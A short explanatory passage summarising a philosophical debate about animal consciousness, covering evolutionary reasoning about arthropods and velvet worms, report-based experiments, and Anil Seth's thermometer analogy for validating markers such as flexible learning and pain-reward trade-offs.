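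This reply narrows the disagreement. De Weerd and Dung agree that evolutionary reasoning can help once there is independent evidence about which animals are conscious. If arthropods turn out to be conscious, for instance, researchers should examine their close relatives, the velvet worms. And if consciousness evolved separately in two lineages and has the same role in both, they would take that as tentative evidence that it must have that role. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far to rely on evolutionary reasoning. On the central objection, that a common currency needn't be felt, Veit refers readers to another article.

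Starting with living animals also has a weakness. De Weerd and Dung say the experiments they favour need only modest assumptions, such as that consciousness usually contributes to what people report. Epiphenomenalists deny even that, and experiments that rely on reports still have trouble separating feeling from access to information.

According to Mikhalevich, the neuroscientist Anil Seth expects researchers to work their way out of the circle as physicists did with temperature. Early thermometers and theories of heat were both poor, but each helped to improve the other. Researchers could likewise check whether the proposed signs of consciousness, such as flexible learning and a willingness to trade pain against reward, tend to occur in the same species. If they did, that would suggest the signs reflect one real capacity, but it wouldn't show that the capacity is felt, because only humans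 can tell us what they feel.
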